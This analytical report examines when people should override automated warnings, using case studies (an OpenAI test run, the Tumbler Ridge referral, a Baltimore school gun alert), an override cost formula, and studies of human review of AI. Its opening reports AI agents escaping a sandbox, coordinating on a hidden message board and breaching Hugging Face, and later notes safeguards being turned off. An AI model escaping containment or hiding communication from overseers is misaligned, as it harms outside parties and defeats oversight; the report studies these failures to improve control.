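Policy may also have contributed. After the incident, OpenAI announced that it would define which kinds of agent behaviour staff must escalate and clarify who decides whether to pause a run, which suggests that it had lacked clear rules on both. OpenAI has also told staff to pause an activity if they can't rule out a severe alert within 30 minutes.

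The best-documented problem is poor communication. The responders knew about the message board on 27 June, and another team had seen an agent using it a month earlier. Yet when OpenAI repaired the package service on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know the board existed. The repairs closed the weaknesses that responders had found, and the tests resumed. By the end of 8 July, agents had reached the internet again and set up a new message board.

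This kind of gap can occur when an authority gradient makes junior staff hesitate to bring their superiors bad news, or when nobody has told staff which findings to report or to whom. OpenAI's plan to write escalation rules fits the second explanation better, but the company hasn't said who spoke to whom between 27 June and 5 July.

It is also unclear whether stopping the run would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The agents that carried it out escaped through a different weakness that they found after the repairs, and other runs would have continued. A wider halt might have achieved more. The research model that did most of the damage had trained during the weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet, and OpenAI found that agents shared more serious information with each other as one of the training runs went on.

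OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." It also estimated that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. But an earlier alert helps only if the people who receive it act. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, staff received a true alert and let the run continue.

### The Tumbler Ridge referral decision

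On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Later that month, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had detected and banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not referred her to police.

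OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), explained the company's decisions in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account for breaking the rules. It did not contact the police because, O'Leary wrote, it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" of violence, its threshold for doing so.

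Nobody disputes that software flagged the account, people reviewed it, and OpenAI banned it without telling the police. The dispute is over who decided not to tell the police, and why. Van Rootselaar also had a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the police had named her.

The first evidence of disagreement inside the company came from the press. The Peak, a Canadian newsletter, relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that some employees thought the conversations showed intent to commit real violence, and that several had urged senior leaders to alert the police. O'Leary's letter doesn't mention any disagreement. She wrote that "we" did not identify imminent planning, but "we" could mean the reviewers, their superiors or both.

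In September 2026, 30 people who were at the school during the attack filed complaints in a San Francisco federal court, bringing the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended telling the police and that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled them. MLex's *OpenAI puts image over safety, new lawsuits contend in Canadian mass shooting* (2026) describes the central allegation as executives putting the company's image ahead of public safety. OpenAI denies the claims, as Bond (2026) reported in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*.

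British Columbia's government sued later that month. It alleges that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders overruled the safety staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which relays a report in the *Guardian*. The province bases this allegation on whistleblowers who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*, so the allegation doesn't independently confirm their account. The two sets of plaintiffs also blame somewhat different people.

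The company's account and the allegations could both be partly true. OpenAI said in a blog post quoted by NPR (2026) that it notifies the police when conversations indicate a risk to others that is both imminent and credible. The survivors' complaints, quoted by OPB, allege that the investigators decided the conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people." That finding does not cover when an attack might happen. The investigators could have recommended a referral because the threat was credible, while someone more senior refused because it did not seem imminent.

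If the decision followed from the threshold, policy is the main explanation. O'Leary gave some support for this when she wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may never mention the target, means and timing of planned violence. She added that OpenAI would have reported the same account under the new criteria. But this doesn't show that the old threshold was the real reason for the decision in 2025, because leaders worried about publicity could also have cited that threshold.

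If the plaintiffs are right, the case follows the first route, in which the person in charge dismisses the warning. The flag would also have been much stronger than a typical automated one, because trained staff had checked it and agreed with it. On this account, the employees did speak up, so encouraging them to be bolder would not have helped. They would have needed either the power to contact the police themselves or someone outside the company's leadership they could appeal to.

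A senior person may have had the right to make the final decision. Reporting a user means giving private conversations to the police, and a company may reasonably want someone senior to approve that. Whether the leaders used their authority improperly to override the warning depends on their reasons. To judge those, one would have to ask whether they would still have refused to report the same conversations if doing so had posed no risk to the company's reputation.

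The courts have not yet decided any of this. In September, OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss the cases (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). It has also gone to court in British Columbia to challenge the provincial privacy commissioner's order to produce documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

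In the latest development, on 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT, which OpenAI and Altman had fought to keep secret. *Tumbler Ridge* (Owen, 2026) reports that the judge found OpenAI and Altman had not shown compelling reasons for secrecy. She allowed only narrow redactions, such as removing instructions for making weapons. The ruling concerns public access to the records and doesn't decide whether OpenAI was negligent.

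The conversations should help outsiders judge whether the company's reviewers could reasonably have thought no attack was imminent, but they can't show who overruled whom. That would take internal messages from June 2025, or testimony from the people who wrote and received the recommendation.

Unlike the reviewers, readers of the conversations will also know that a shooting followed. To judge the threshold fairly, one would need to know how many similar accounts OpenAI reviewed and how many of those users went on to hurt anyone. O'Leary's letter gives neither number. A referral also might not have prevented the shooting, because the police would still have had to find grounds to act eight months before it happened.

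### The Baltimore County gun alert

In 2023, Baltimore County Public Schools in Maryland decided to add Omnilert's gun-detection software to about 7,000 security cameras. The software searches camera images for guns and sends any alert to people trained to recognise guns, according to Center Maryland's *Baltimore County schools add gun detection software to 7,000 security cameras* (2023). The schools rely on these people to reject false alerts.

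On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School after football practice, and the software mistook the bag for a gun. Particle News, a news aggregator, gives a timeline from district records. The software raised the alert at 7:04, and the district's safety staff had cancelled it by 7:06. But the school's principal reported the alert at 7:17, and police arrived at about 7:23.

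The reviewers had therefore made the right decision within two minutes, but 17 minutes later the police acted as if the flag still stood. AFRO reported that the principal had told a school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who then called the county police. Officers pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him before they found out what he had been holding.

Allen and three friends sued in November 2026. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) recounts their complaint. They say that eight officers ran towards them and handcuffed all four, that the officers had not seen the cancellation, and that after the search one officer remarked, "It's the Omnilert."

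The public accounts don't explain why the principal reported an alert that safety staff had cancelled 11 minutes earlier. Perhaps the principal had not seen the cancellation, in which case the district should make sure that a cancellation reaches everyone who received the alert. Or the principal may have seen it and wanted someone to check in person, in which case the district needs a rule about whether a principal may reopen an alert that safety staff have cancelled.

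There is no sign that anyone pressured the safety staff to cancel the alert or pressured the principal to report it. But the camera alert, which reviewers had already rejected, may have seemed more reliable each time a person in authority passed it on. Police who hear from a school officer that a principal has reported a gun may assume that somebody saw one.

The district at first said that the system had worked as intended, then announced retraining about a week later, The Baltimore Banner reported. The software and the first reviewers may well have done what the district expected, since reviewers are there to catch false alerts. But the arrangement as a whole failed because the first reviewers' decision didn't reach the police. The Banner also quoted Julian Jones, a county councilman and former fire chief, as saying that serious incidents have "multiple failure points."

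After reviewing the incident, the district promised annual retraining and clearer instructions for principals and school resource officers on handling alerts after school hours. This suggests it saw the problem as one of communication and training. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education also investigated and sent its findings to the superintendent, with a written response due by 9 January. The district said the findings affirmed what it had told staff and families after its own review.

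The students allege a more serious failure. *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026) reports their claim that officials introduced the software with no standards or protocols to protect against false alerts. The claim seems too strong if it means there was no protection at all, because the district had reviewers who quickly cancelled this alert. It is more plausible if it is about what should happen after a cancellation, and the district later clarified its instructions on that point.

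The same thing could happen with the database monitor. An engineer might check a flag, find it false and clear it, but a colleague who had seen the original alert might then shut down the customers' service anyway. The log would show a correct override, even though the customers would have lost service just as if nobody had checked the flag.

### Comparing the three cases

Superiors are alleged to have overruled a warning in only one of the three cases, and OpenAI denies that allegation. Workload is harder to assess because the public accounts don't include how many other alerts OpenAI's on-call staff had that day, how many accounts its reviewers had to judge, or how often Kenwood's principal received gun alerts. Warning fatigue could have contributed to any of the cases without appearing in the records that are now public.

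| | OpenAI, June 2026 | Tumbler Ridge, June 2025 | Baltimore County, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the flag true? | Yes | Yes, judging by the later attack | No |
| Who saw it? | Security responders and on-call staff | Human reviewers, and senior leaders according to employees | Safety staff and the principal |
| Who decided? | On-call staff advised; OpenAI has not said who had the final word | OpenAI says "we"; plaintiffs say leaders overruled staff | Safety staff cancelled the alert; the principal still reported it |
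| On what grounds? | Not stated | OpenAI cites its referral threshold; plaintiffs allege concern for its image | Safety staff judged that there was no gun; the principal's reasons are unclear |
| Best-supported explanation | Poor communication, perhaps with unclear policy | Policy on OpenAI's account, authority on the plaintiffs' | Poor communication |
| What remains unknown? | Why staff thought the run could continue, and whether anyone felt pressure to let it | Who made the final decision, and whether publicity influenced it | Whether the principal knew about the cancellation |

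## Calculating whether overrides prevent more harm than they cause

To judge an override policy, an organisation has to weigh the harm done when people dismiss true warnings against the harm prevented when they dismiss false ones, rather than rely on the policy's most famous disaster or success. The calculation is simple, and it shows how much pressure from a superior a sound policy can withstand before it does more harm than good. Realistic numbers are harder to find. The best field data come from breast screening, bail courts and child protection, where people set aside automated advice every day, though usually on their own judgement rather than a superior's orders.

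### A rule for permitting overrides

As before, *p* is the share of warnings that are true, and *t* is the share of true warnings that people override. In this section, *f* is the share of false warnings that people override, which was earlier called *u*. Earlier, *f* was the monitor's false-alarm rate. Overriding a true warning causes an average harm of *M*, and heeding a false one causes a harm of *F*.

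If everyone must obey every warning, the only cost is the disruption from false ones, which averages (1 − *p*)*F* per warning. If people may override, that cost falls to (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*F*, but they also override some true warnings, which adds *ptM*. Subtracting the second policy's cost from the first gives:

gain per warning from permitting overrides = (1 − *p*)*fF* − *ptM*

The gain is positive when:

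*f*/*t* > [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [*M*/*F*]

The left side measures how much more readily people override false warnings than true ones. The right side is the odds that a warning is true, multiplied by how many times worse it is to dismiss a true warning than to heed a false one.

Suppose a hypothetical monitor has *p* = 0.1, *M* = 20 and *F* = 1, with *M* and *F* measured in hours of lost work. The threshold is (0.1/0.9) × 20, or about 2.2. Without pressure from a lead, engineers override 90% of the false warnings and 30% of the true ones, so *f*/*t* is 3 and overrides help. If a lead presses them to keep the work moving, and they still override 90% of the false warnings but now 80% of the true ones, *f*/*t* falls to about 1.1. That is below the threshold, so overrides now cause more harm than they prevent.

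| Policy | Cost from true warnings | Cost from false warnings | Total per warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always obey | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Always ignore | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Permit overrides, no pressure (*t* = 0.3) | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.69 |
| Permit overrides, under pressure (*t* = 0.8) | 1.60 | 0.09 | 1.69 |

Compared with strict obedience, the engineers save 0.21 hours per warning when left alone and lose 0.79 hours under pressure, even though they handle false warnings the same way in both cases. The gain disappears once *t* passes about 0.41, so permission to override stops saving time if the lead persuades the engineers to override just one more true warning in ten.

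Real pressure would probably also make people override more false warnings, which is an improvement, but that share can't increase much when it is already 90%. If a superior's word tripled the odds of overriding any warning (the invented figure used earlier to illustrate authority's effect), *f* would rise from 90% to 96% and *t* from 30% to 56%. The gain of 0.21 would become a loss of 0.26.

The same rule is easier to use as a ratio. Overrides help if there are more than *M*/*F* sound overrides for each unsound one, and here *M*/*F* is 20. The engineers' ratio is 27 to 1 when left alone and about 10 to 1 under pressure. In the invented accident example, supervisors were right about 950 of the 1,000 warnings they overrode, a ratio of 19 to 1. With the same *M* and *F*, they would do slightly more harm than good despite being right 95% of the time. The ratio can also be calculated from reviews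 of hospital overrides. It was about 5 to 1 in the intensive-care study whose reviewers judged 84% of drug-interaction overrides appropriate.

*M* must be averaged over all the true warnings that people override, including those where luck prevented any harm. If one in ten leads to an accident with a loss of 200 hours, *M* is 20. Irreversible damage can make it far larger. Suppose that losing the customers' records would do 1,000 times as much harm as a short delay. Even if an engineer correctly clears 90 of the database monitor's 100 false flags, the company would do better to forbid overrides if the engineer also overrides more than about one true flag in a hundred. An engineer who compares the record counts might be that accurate, but almost certainly not one who judges by the look of the command.

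The comparison assumes that people who are not allowed to override a warning will obey it. If a ban on overrides leads them to mute the monitor instead, the company has to count the dangers that then go unflagged.

### When a superior's word carries no information

Imagine a lead who says "carry on" after every flag, and an engineer who always complies. Then *f* and *t* are both 1. The same problem arises at any lower rate if people override true and false warnings equally often, because an override then reveals nothing about whether the danger is real. Bayes' theorem makes this precise:

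share of overridden warnings that are true = *pt* / [*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

When *f* = *t*, this equals *p*. In the example, 10% of all warnings are true. Of the warnings the engineers override when left alone, 3.6% are true, so their decisions carry a good deal of information. Under pressure the figure is 9%, close to the 10% expected if they picked warnings at random.

With *f* = *t*, the gain per warning becomes *f*[(1 − *p*)*F* − *pM*]. Its sign depends only on *p*, *F* and *M*, so the skill of the person overriding doesn't affect it. Here the bracket is −1.1, so each override loses 1.1 hours on average. With a less accurate monitor or a milder danger, the bracket could be positive, but then the company would gain most by overriding every warning and might as well switch the monitor off. Either way, it has no reason to give override authority to someone whose overrides are uninformative.

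Even such a lead will usually be right, because nine warnings in ten are false here. To find out whether the lead's judgement adds anything, the company would have to compare how often the lead says it after false warnings and after true ones. A lead may do well by that measure if they know that the copy passed a test that morning, but not if they know only that the deadline is near.

### What the coding testers' decisions imply

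Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, each of whom approved or blocked one planted dangerous command, provides a count for *t*. The company also ran the classifier on the same commands, so we can work out what the two would have stopped in combination:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
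| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier alone stopped 89.0% of the commands. If a person's approval could cancel the classifier's block, only the 137 commands (13.0%) that both blocked would be stopped. If either could block a command, 943 (89.6%) would be stopped. The same human decisions would therefore remove most of the protection if approval counted as an override, and add slightly to it if not.

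Catching even those six would take a lot of work, because somebody would have to review every command. The testers also did worse on the commands that the classifier missed, where their help mattered most. They blocked only 5% of those, compared with 15% of the commands that it caught, perhaps because the commands it misses also look harmless to people.

In Claude Code, the product in the experiment, a blocked agent usually finds another way to proceed or asks the user for permission. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the software returns to manual approval. People therefore take over after repeated blocks, when an action is more likely than usual to be dangerous or the classifier is more likely than usual to be wrong.

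The 13.0% depends on people behaving the same after an explicit warning as they did after an ordinary permission prompt. A warning that gave its reason could make them far more careful. If they cancelled only a tenth of the classifier's blocks, the two together would still stop 80% of the commands. But an engineer whose lead is waiting has a reason to approve the command that the testers didn't have. The 89.6% depends on a similar assumption, because people who know a classifier is checking may look less carefully at what it lets through.

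Every planted command was dangerous, so *f* also can't be estimated from the counts, but they do limit *f*/*t*. Testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked, so *t* is about 0.85. Even if they had approved every harmless command that it wrongly blocked, *f*/*t* would be only about 1.17. If one warning in ten were true, permitting overrides would help only if overriding a true warning did less than about ten and a half times as much harm as heeding a false one.

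### Breast screening panels

Breast screening offers direct evidence on how the same experts treat flags from an AI and from a colleague. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues) covers 54,991 women in Sweden. Two radiologists and an AI system each read every woman's mammogram. If any of them flagged it, a panel discussed whether to recall her for more tests.

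| Who flagged the mammogram | Panel discussed | Panel recalled | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| AI alone | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| Two radiologists | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25%) |
| AI and both radiologists | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34%) |

The panels recalled a third as many women after a flag from the AI alone as after a flag from one radiologist, but found twice as many cancers among them. When two readers flagged the same woman, the panels recalled a smaller share of women if one reader was the AI than if both were radiologists, and found almost seven times as many cancers.

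These figures suggest that the panels gave too much weight to a colleague's concern and too little to the AI's flags, but they don't prove it, because they cover only the women who were recalled. A panel might have picked out the few AI flags with a visible tumour and been right to dismiss nearly all the rest. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports the researchers' caution that mammograms flagged only by the AI may contain signs that are less obvious to a radiologist. The researchers planned to later count the cancers that appeared between screenings, which would show how many the panels had missed.

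The number of missed cancers could matter a great deal even if only a small share of the women whose AI flags the panels dismissed had cancer. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of these 1,800 women did. The panels would have missed 18 cancers, about as many as they found in this group, and correctly dismissed 99 flags for each cancer they missed. Dismissing the flags would then have prevented more harm than it caused only if missing a cancer was less than 99 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman.

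German radiologists seem to have been more willing to act on an AI's alert. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a "safety net" that prompts radiologists to reconsider a suspicious mammogram. They saw this alert in 2,233 examinations and accepted it in 1,077 (48%). Those acceptances led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or one diagnosis for every 11 alerts shown. Radiologists saw the alert in only 0.9% of examinations, whereas in Sweden the AI alone flagged 3.4%. A more selective alert may deserve more trust, so the difference may not be due to the radiologists' attitudes.

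Neither study varied the status of the people who opposed the AI, but the Swedish result is still relevant to authority. If a group discounts a warning because it came from a machine, a junior member who wants to defend it is at a disadvantage even before anyone senior speaks.

### Judges who depart from risk scores

Bail judges provide the most discouraging evidence about overrides. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large American city where an algorithm predicts whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again before trial. The algorithm recommends release or detention, and the judge decides. According to NBER's summary of the research, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, which are closer to warnings.

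Two problems make such decisions hard to grade. First, a judge who releases more people may give more weight to the harm of detention, which is a disagreement about *M* and *F* rather than a mistake. Second, nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues handled the first problem by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For the second, they relied on the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. Lenient judges release people whom stricter judges would detain, and the outcomes of those released help to estimate what detained defendants would have done.

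On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of about 15%. Roughly 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random, which is a real example of the *f* = *t* case. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, points out that there were only 62 judges, so the 10% who did better are about six people.

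An organisation that wanted to give override authority only to people like those six would struggle to identify them in advance. The better and worse judges had similar years of experience, and they overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked alike on paper. But the better judges were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they put more weight on facts that the algorithm lacked, such as mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the others put more weight on demographic factors, including race.

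The worse judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After they heard a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent felony, their release rate for other defendants fell by about 12 percentage points within two work periods, according to NBER's graph. The better judges showed no such drop.

No superior told these judges what to do, but voters sometimes put pressure on them. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before an election, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. They soon returned to their usual practice. Misconduct rates changed little, so the pressure led judges to follow the algorithm more often without making their decisions more accurate.

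Evidence from other professions is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite research in which hiring managers who often overrode recommendations made worse hires. In another study, many doctors who departed from guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat did no better than chance. But doctors and their close relatives are less likely than others to follow guidelines on medication, which may reflect expertise that the guidelines leave out.

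### Supervisors who override mandatory investigations

Child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, comes closest to having a formal override authority. Since August 2016, a model there has scored calls about possible child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. Under the first version, a score of 18 or more for the risk that a child would enter foster care made an investigation "mandatory" (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020). This was a hard stop for call workers, who could close such a call without an investigation only if a supervisor approved.

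Under the first version, staff investigated 61% of mandatory referrals, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), so supervisors overrode the other 39%. The county documents and reviews these overrides. Staff also investigated 31% of low-scoring referrals, so they were not simply following the model in either direction.

A software fault allowed researchers to test the staff's judgement. Some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, making some scores too high and others too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had seen. Staff overrode 34% of all the mandatory flags and 43% of those that should not have appeared, a ratio of about 1.3. They could evidently recognise mistaken flags to some extent, but the difference in override rates was not large.

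That ratio also can't be used directly in the formula, because a false flag here means one that the software miscalculated. The child might still have been in danger, just as a child with a correctly calculated flag might have been safe.

Staff did better at noticing risks that the fault had hidden. Among referrals that displayed a score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher for investigation, compared with about 30% of the others. Investigators, who never saw the scores, then accepted more than half of the first group for services and 15% of the second. The call workers had the caller's account and the original records, and they had learned the job before the model existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues were unsure whether people trained with the score from the start would do as well.

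A randomised trial of a similar tool gives stronger evidence that discretion can help. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied 4,681 children reported to a child-protection agency. Teams of about five workers, led by at least one supervisor, decided which families to investigate. For a randomly chosen group of families, the team could look up a risk score and was free to ignore it. Children in that group had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the rest.

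The teams did not achieve this by investigating more high-scoring children. Their discussion notes suggest that the score led them to think harder about what it left out, such as whether a family's situation had changed since an earlier report. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams probably did better than the algorithm would have done alone, or than they would have done under a rule requiring investigation above some score. They calculated this from the trial's data because the law did not allow a group in which the algorithm decided by itself.

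Other agencies may not see the same benefit. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) examined a county where a technical limitation let staff see risk scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Across about 130,000 observations, access to the score led staff to investigate fewer low-risk referrals. It had no measurable effect on higher-risk referrals, where the score would have served as a warning, and its influence faded over time.

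The child-protection teams may have outperformed the judges because they discussed each case together, whereas a judge decides alone. They also knew that the score left out the new allegation. Either advantage could help an engineer who has to judge a monitor's flag. But a supervisor led each team, and nobody measured how often the others deferred to the supervisor, so we can't tell from the trial whether discussion would still have helped if the leader had wanted a particular answer.

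### People who follow wrong automated advice

The case for letting people override warnings assumes that they will notice when the system is wrong, but they often don't. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses monitored patients remotely and rated their concern for each one from 0 to 10. They always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results, and in some conditions they also saw an AI's prediction of whether the patient would soon need emergency care, notes on the relevant data, or both.

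Accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%. When the AI was most wrong, performance fell by more than 100%. Good performance meant more concern for emergencies and less for other patients, so a fall that large suggests participants became more concerned about the other patients than about the emergencies. Adding the notes made little difference, even when they didn't support the prediction. The researchers thought the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, had drawn attention away from everything else on the screen.

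Most participants were students, and they rated concern rather than treating anyone. The result is still a serious objection to relying on human review as a safeguard, because participants followed the AI despite having the evidence in front of them. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova with a similar implication, in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

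In the formula, people who obey every warning have *f* = *t* = 0, so letting them override gains nothing. This kind of automation bias makes permission to override useless, and authority pressure can make it harmful. Telling staff who obey every warning to trust their own judgement more helps only if they then override more false warnings without overriding many more true ones. With the figures in the first example, each percentage point added to *t* cancels the benefit of more than two points added to *f*.

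The formula leaves out dangers that the system fails to flag, because *p*, *t* and *f* describe only the warnings that appear. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports an experiment with 60 mammograms, including 14 in which the AI had missed a cancer. On those 14, radiologists working without the AI detected 71% of the cancers, and those working with it detected 39%. Eye-tracking showed that the radiologists with the AI searched the images slightly less. An engineer who relies on the database monitor might likewise stop reading the commands it lets through. The company would then lose some of the protection the engineer used to provide, even if nobody overrode a flag.

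Whether people trust a system too much or too little also depends on how their organisation trains them and what it expects of them. Kahn and colleagues compare two missile-defence systems, citing the US Army's Patriot as a case where people followed wrong directions from the automation and the US Navy's AEGIS as one where a bias against the automation caused harm. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the type of task matters too. Researchers have mostly found too much trust in diagnostic tasks, where there is a fact to discover, and too much doubt in tasks that involve forecasting human behaviour, where any prediction will sometimes fail. The nurses and the judges fit that pattern, but radiologists have made both errors on the same task. In Sweden they dismissed the AI's flags, and in the eye-tracking experiment they missed the cancers that the AI missed.

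## Deciding who may override a warning, and on what terms

In the hypothetical figures above, pressure from a lead turned a useful override policy into a harmful one. An organisation can reduce that risk by choosing which warnings people may override, who must agree and what happens while they decide. Nobody seems to have tested these choices while a superior was pressing for the work to continue. The trials come from prescribing software, where a doctor usually decides alone, and the AI companies' documents mostly describe what the companies intend to do.

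### Soft or hard stop

Warfarin, which prevents blood clots, can cause serious bleeding in patients who also take the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. In a trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to two groups. When clinicians in the control group ordered both drugs, a pharmacist intervened as usual. The other group got a "nearly hard stop," which, according to Penn Medicine, blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs.

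Clinicians dropped the order (did not order the drug again within ten minutes) after 111 of 194 near-hard stops (57.2%), compared with 20 of 148 warnings (13.5%) in the control group. But the university's ethics board ended the trial after six months because four patients had waited for drugs they needed immediately, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. None came to harm. According to Strom, the same board had at first refused the trial because it thought the new warning was so sure to work that withholding it from the control group would be unethical.

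If clinicians had dropped only 13.5% of the 194 orders, they would have dropped about 26 instead of 111. The near-hard stop therefore changed about 85 orders and delayed four necessary treatments, or one delay for every 21 changes. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how many of those patients would otherwise have bled, which a count of orders doesn't measure. The hospitals later went back to having a pharmacist call the doctor. About 300 of their patients a year still receive both drugs, sometimes for good reason, so a hard stop that no one could override would be a mistake.

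Later reviews generally favour alerts but also report harms. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* covers 69 studies, almost all of which found that alerts improved prescribing. It also mentions the delays in Strom's trial and another study in which surgical infections rose after an alert encouraged shorter courses of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery. Most of the alerts it covers were not hard stops. Emily Powers and colleagues reviewed hard stops in 2018 and found that they could be effective, but some clinicians worked around them and some patients waited longer for care.

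Hard stops may have another advantage, which Strom's trial did not measure. An engineer who has no power to release a command can't give in to a lead who wants it released. The lead has to ask someone who can release it, or whoever controls the monitor's settings.

Users also find ways around stops that interrupt them too often. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI staff used the company's coding agent, Codex. A sizable minority had allowed it to run any command beginning with "python," and such a command can do almost anything. One settings file permanently allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its safeguards turned off.

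Anthropic reserves Claude Code's hard denies for a few kinds of action, such as sending secrets to an outside address. An organisation can add its own rules, which apply even when one of its users asks for an exception. While the classifier is running, the software also suspends any user's rule broad enough to let commands skip the classifier.

After repeated blocks, Claude Code goes back to manual approval, whereas Codex ends the run. Manual approval lets the work continue if the classifier is wrong, but it returns the decision to people, who missed most of the planted commands in Anthropic's experiment. Ending the run avoids that problem but wastes the run if the blocks were mistaken.

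A hard stop makes most sense where the warning is usually right, or where waiting does little harm compared with a missed danger. It would suit an urgent prescription poorly, but it would work well for deleting the old copy of the customers' records, because the company loses little by keeping both copies until morning.

### Why stopping should take less than proceeding

Suppose ten people at the company can each override the monitor alone, and each would wrongly override a given true warning 10% of the time. If they judge independently, there is a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) that at least one of them would override it. A lead who wants the work to continue could ask them one by one to find that person.

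The same arithmetic applies to stopping. If each of the ten has a 2% chance of wrongly halting a given harmless job, there is an 18% chance that at least one will (1 − 0.98¹⁰). The more people who can use a power alone, the more often one of them will use it wrongly. Where a missed danger does far more damage than a delay, it is therefore reasonable to let any one person stop the work but require more than one to approve continuing against a warning.

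OpenAI has adopted part of this approach. Staff who receive its most severe alerts are allowed to end the experiment concerned, and OpenAI says it is working on a way to shut down evaluations automatically if staff don't respond quickly.

Stopping can also be dangerous. The four patients in Philadelphia waited for treatment because a computer had stopped it, and halting a database move halfway could leave customers without a working copy of their records. The organisation has to decide beforehand how to stop each kind of work and leave it in a safe state. If needless stops are frequent or expensive, managers will have a good argument for taking away the power to stop work.

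A decision to restart deserves the same scrutiny as an override, because it is also a decision to proceed. When OpenAI resumed its hacking tests after repairing the package service, agents were back on the internet within about a day. The company now intends to clarify who has the final word on a list of decisions that includes approving restoration.

### A second approver

Requiring a second person to agree to an override helps only if that person would sometimes refuse. The table adds a second approver to the earlier hypothetical case of engineers under pressure, in which one warning in ten is true and dismissing a true one costs 20 hours of work, against one hour for heeding a false one. It leaves out the approver's own time:

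| Who must agree to an override | True warnings overridden | False warnings overridden | Hours lost per warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 80% | 90% | 1.69 |
| Engineer and a colleague under the same lead | 64% | 81% | 1.45 |
| Engineer and an independent outsider | 24% | 81% | 0.65 |
| Engineer and an outsider who usually copies the engineer | 69% | 88% | 1.48 |
| Nobody may override | 0% | 0% | 0.90 |

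The colleague gives way to the lead as often as the engineer does. The independent outsider feels no pressure and would override 30% of true warnings and 90% of false ones. Four times in five, the outsider in the fourth row approves whatever the engineer has approved, and the rest of the time judges independently. Permitting overrides is better than forbidding them only with the independent outsider. Even that result is optimistic, because a true warning that looks false to one careful person will often look false to another.

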